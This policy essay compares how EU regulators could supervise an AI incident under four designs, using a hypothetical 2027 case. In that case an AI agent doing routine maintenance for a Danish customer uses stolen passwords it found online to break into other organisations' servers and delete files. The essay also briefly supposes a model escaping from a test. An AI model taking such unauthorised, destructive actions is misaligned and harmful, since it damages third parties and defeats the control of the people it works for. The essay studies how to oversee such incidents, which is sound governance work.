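In this example, an American developer sells an AI agent throughout the EU from its office in Dublin. On 3 May 2027 it learns that the agent, while doing routine maintenance for a software company in Denmark, found stolen passwords online and used them to enter other organisations' servers. The agent deleted files at a parcel company in Poland, a hotel group in Portugal and a university in Austria. The developer also made the underlying model, which is on sale in all 27 member states. Nobody knows yet whether the fault lies in the model, in the agent's software or in the permissions the Danish customer gave it. The AI Act's exemption for testing does not apply, because the agent was working for a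 paying customer.

### 27 national authorities

The closest existing rules to this design are the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. A provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the countries where it happened, according to INNOQ's *Article 73*. It has at most 15 days, or two days if the infringement is widespread or the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. Under these rules, the developer would have to report to Warsaw, Lisbon and Vienna by 18 May, or by 5 May if damage in three countries counts as widespread. Legislators would first have to extend the reporting duty, because many agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*.

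Any of the 27 authorities could then ask questions and test the agent. The authorities in the three countries with damaged organisations could inspect the servers, the Danish authority could find out what the customer had told the agent to do, and the Irish authority could visit the developer's office. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the cause of such an incident is hard to find because the harm may come from how a model, outside tools and a customer's settings work together, and because the evidence is spread among several companies. In this case, the evidence would also be spread among five countries.

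If the developer did not fix the problem, the Polish authority could restrict the agent in Poland and notify the others. They and the Commission would have three months to object. If nobody did, the restriction would count as justified, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*, and the other countries would have to restrict the agent too. A single national order could therefore take effect across the EU within a few months. If somebody objected, the Commission would have six months to decide whether the Polish restriction was justified, according to the provision published by ai-act-law.eu.

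But no authority has to find the cause on behalf of the others, and some may lack the staff to try. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) see a weakness in the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Unlike the EDPB, it cannot issue binding decisions to settle disputes between national authorities. The Commission can partly fill this gap by ruling on a restriction, but only after an authority has imposed it.

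### A lead authority in Dublin

If AI supervision copied the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the parcel company would complain in Warsaw, and the Polish authority would have six weeks to send the complaint to Ireland. The Irish authority would have another six weeks to confirm that it was the lead authority. If both used the full time allowed by the GDPR's new procedural rules, the lead would not be confirmed until 26 July. Ireland would probably start much sooner after such a conspicuous incident, but Zhou reports that in the GDPR's first year, the Irish data protection authority sometimes waited months for complaint files from other countries.

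Ireland's draft decision would be due in late October 2028, or a year later in a complex case. If the other authorities then disputed it, the final decision could lawfully arrive in July 2030. By that time the developer might have replaced the model several times.

Poland would not have to wait that long to protect its own companies. It could suspend the agent on its territory for up to three months and ask the board of national authorities for a binding decision within two weeks. It could easily show urgency because the agent had been deleting files.

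This design needs only one team of evaluators per developer. But Ireland would have to pay for a team that can test frontier models for the whole EU, and a developer could change its evaluators by moving its office.

The AI Act has no one-stop-shop for AI systems. Zhou sees this as a further step towards decentralisation and warns that a company dealing with several national authorities could face a heavier burden. The 2026 amendments have since removed this problem for model developers' own systems, but not for companies that build on someone else's model.

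### The Commission alone

This design is close to current law. The AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent, because the same company made them. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must report the incident to the AI Office. The law firm Freshfields distinguishes this duty from the one for high-risk systems. The Act doesn't specify how many days the developer has to report.

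Ireland would still have a special position. Under the final text of the AI Omnibus from the Council of the EU (2026), when an incident involves a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises, the AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. If the agent were high-risk, that country would be Ireland, where nothing had been damaged. Ireland would also receive copies of the AI Office's requests for information. The text does not require the AI Office to send the report to Poland, Portugal or Austria.

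The Commission would still need help from national authorities. The AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority before searching the Dublin office, and it might also need an Irish judge's permission. The Danish customer would remain under Danish supervision, because the AI Office has exclusive competence over a system's users only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. The AI Office could ask the Danish authority to investigate on its behalf.

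One decision by the Commission could restrict the agent in all 27 countries. If Poland asked the Commission on 18 May to act, the Commission would have to reply by 18 September, but the case itself would have no deadline. If it took as long as the Google Search case, it would end in September 2029.

If the Commission did nothing, the damaged organisations would have fewer options than a gatekeeper's competitors, who can sue under the DMA. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives private parties no right to sue, so the parcel company would need to rely on other laws. They also note that the competent authority must take appropriate measures after a serious incident with a high-risk system, while the Commission can choose whether to intervene when the incident involves a model.

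### A central body with joint teams

Under a system modelled on banking supervision, a team would have been monitoring the developer before 3 May. It would know the model's earlier test results and the engineers who could explain them. It could also demand a precaution, such as requiring the agent to ask a human before using any password it finds, without first proving a violation.

But the rules for choosing the team's members would need to change. If membership depended on where a company has a presence, as it does for banks, a developer that sells to the whole EU from one office in Ireland would get a team of central and Irish staff, with nobody from the four other countries involved. Counting customers instead, as AMLA does, would solve that but might put almost every country on the team. A small permanent team that could add members after an incident seems more practical.

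Final approval after the board's vote would normally take no more than two weeks, but the investigation before the vote would have no deadline. Delays would most likely occur while the team consulted many authorities or waited for the few people who can evaluate a model.

The AI Office could already try a modest version of this. The AI Omnibus allows it to appoint experts, auditors and investigative teams from national authorities, if those authorities agree, so it could send a mixed team to Denmark and Poland in May 2027. But the provision covers AI systems, while the AI Act's rules on evaluating models mention only independent experts. A national authority could also refuse to lend people it needed itself. The European Digital Agency that de Streel and Meyers propose would make joint work permanent.

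| | 27 national authorities | Lead authority in Dublin | Commission alone | Central body with joint teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask first | Any national authority | Ireland | The Commission | The developer's standing team |
| Who can test the model | Any authority with the skills | Ireland, with help from others | The Commission or its experts | The team and central specialists |
| Who can order a change | Each country at home, with possible effect across the EU | Ireland, or others at home for three months if urgent | The Commission | The central body, after a majority vote |
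| Where the case can stall | Finding the cause | Investigation and draft decision | Opening and finishing the case | Consultation and the queue for specialists |
| Time limits if existing law were copied | 15 days to report (2 if widespread), 3 months to object, 6 months for the Commission to rule | 15 to 27 months for a draft, just over 3 years in total with a dispute | 4 months to answer a national request, none for the case | About 2 weeks for final approval, none for the investigation |

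The time limits that make the 27 authorities look fastest on paper start only when the developer reports the incident or one of the authorities issues an order, and an authority would have to work out what the agent did before issuing one. Except for the lead authority's draft, existing law sets deadlines for exchanges between authorities but not for the investigation.

### Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

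The ECB needs more than a hundred joint teams, while an AI supervisor would need about a dozen, so standing teams are more affordable for frontier AI than for banking. But detecting lenient teams would be harder, because the ECB does this by comparing many similar banks. With only 12 developers whose models differ, an unusual result could mean either a lenient team or an unusual model.

The argument for central testing, that one test of a model can serve every country, is weaker for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. In the example, the model worked normally for most customers but caused damage while working for one of them. A central laboratory can examine the model, but someone has to go to Denmark to inspect the customer's set-up.

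The shortage of evaluators also favours central testing. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, METR, a private organisation that evaluates frontier models, has 30 staff and concentrates almost entirely on risks from agents. They put base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 in Britain's AI Security Institute. Most national authorities could hardly build a team like METR's on the AI Office's pay. But moving cases to Brussels does not increase the number of evaluators, and the ECB's strictness may owe as much to its larger staff as to centralisation.

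New models come out faster than supervisors finish cases. A bank's loans change slowly enough for a yearly review, but an order against an AI model can arrive after customers have moved to a newer one. Standing teams suit this pace better than separate cases under the GDPR or the DMA. Novelli and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from the regulation of medical products. A company would describe in advance how it expects to change its AI system and how it will check each change. Once the regulator approved the plan, the company could make those changes without a new assessment. Novelli and colleagues admit that such plans cannot cover spontaneous changes. This is a serious limit for frontier models, since developers often discover a new ability only after training.

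Bank supervisors also work with settled numbers and definitions, such as the ECB's single definition of a bad loan, but there is no accepted measure of how likely an AI agent is to use a stolen password. Even the AI Act's risk classes are hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% did not clearly fit one class. Consistency is less valuable under these conditions, because a central supervisor that chooses a poor test will get the wrong answer for all 27 countries.

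The DMA deals with business practices that competition authorities had investigated for years. Anyone can look at a Google results page, and the operator of a hotel website can see when its traffic falls. In the hypothetical incident, most of the decisive evidence would be in the developer's own records. Competitors could do little to help find it, so an AI supervisor can't rely on complaints as much as the Commission does under the DMA.

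A model may cause harm before it is on sale, for example if it escapes from a test. Banking supervision is the best of the three precedents here because it does not wait for a complaint. The AI Act gives the AI Office some early warning, since developers must notify the office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. Under the code of practice, however, a full report on the model's safety is due only around its release. A national authority would have little to inspect before release if the developer had no offices or computers on its territory.

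Trade secrets are another argument for having few supervisors, since every additional copy of a model's weights could be stolen. To limit this risk, the rules for evaluations already require the European Commission to assess an outside expert's information security before appointing them. They also require a developer's outside lawyers and technical experts who have read a case file to tell the Commission if they join the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

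National security, however, is a reason to involve national authorities. The EU treaties leave it to the member states, and their intelligence services may know things about an attack that the Commission does not. If Polish intelligence suspected that a foreign government had planted the stolen passwords to lure the agent, it might be unwilling to tell an office in Brussels. Bank supervisors seldom have this problem. A joint team could include a Polish official with the necessary security clearance, which a supervisor staffed only from the centre could not easily do.

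### Where scholars disagree

Exclusive central power over general-purpose models prevents disputes between national authorities over a model. Zhou expects it to leave no room for inconsistent enforcement or failed cooperation between countries, and Christoph expects it to avoid the fragmentation that slowed down the GDPR. But an incident can involve both a model and an AI system built on it. If an unrelated German company had built the agent on the American model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a German authority would supervise the agent. Each could conclude that the fault lay in the part the other supervised.

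Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", because nobody has a complete view of the risk. As a first step, they propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already provide under the Act. That would help in the example whichever authority made the final decision. They are less confident than Zhou that the AI Office can do the rest. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted the office's safety unit to have 100 people, far more than it has.

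Novelli and colleagues compare three arrangements at EU level: a department of the Commission, a separate agency, and a mixture of the two, which they consider the most robust. They see advantages in turning the AI Office into an agency, including more freedom from the Commission's politics, but worry that it could become isolated or pursue its own aims. To prevent this, they suggest that the Commission keep units whose work overlaps with the agency's. This would be difficult in AI because both bodies would need the same scarce specialists. They also cite research showing that EU agencies deal mainly with their parent department in the Commission, so an agency might gain less independence than its supporters hope.

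They also want a hub where all the EU and national bodies concerned with AI would make decisions together. To show why one is needed, they cite Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023, which no other data protection authority copied. But a hub that required agreement first might have avoided this inconsistency by blocking the suspension, and OpenAI might then not have made the improvements to ChatGPT that the suspension led to.

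### A second pair of eyes or duplicated work

Suppose the Commission hesitates in May 2027 because its evaluators are busy or Washington is threatening tariffs. Under current law, the Polish authority can only ask the Commission to act, then wait. With an emergency power like the GDPR's, the Polish authority could stop the agent in Poland at once. The parcel company would also call that authority first, in Polish, perhaps before the developer noticed anything.

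A second authority can also find the first one's mistakes, as other countries' authorities did in Ireland's draft decisions on WhatsApp and Meta. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the AI Act's resilience as adequate because supervision has several layers (the AI Office, the AI Board, the scientific panel and the national authorities), and other national authorities may compensate if one fails. The paper adds that this resilience is part of the design but has not yet been demonstrated under stress. The design also has a gap for frontier models, because no national authority is allowed to step in if the AI Office fails.

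The opposing argument is that duplicate demands waste the time of the experts who are hardest to find. If five authorities each asked for the agent's records, the model's weights and interviews with the engineers, the developer's incident team could spend its first weeks answering the same questions, and five groups of evaluators would run much the same tests. National powers could also be abused. Novelli and colleagues want European oversight of how countries with weakening democracies use AI for surveillance. Such a government could also use an emergency power to silence a chatbot that criticised it.

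The objection about waste is convincing for testing but much weaker for powers that need few experts. National authorities could read the developer's answers and the test results, ask for a test to be repeated, and briefly suspend a product without employing their own frontier evaluators. In the example, the developer would answer one set of questions, and all five national authorities would see the answers. Poland could suspend the agent for three months if it gave the central body its evidence, and a board of the other countries would have two weeks to confirm or lift the suspension. That review would also be the main protection against a government using the power for political ends.
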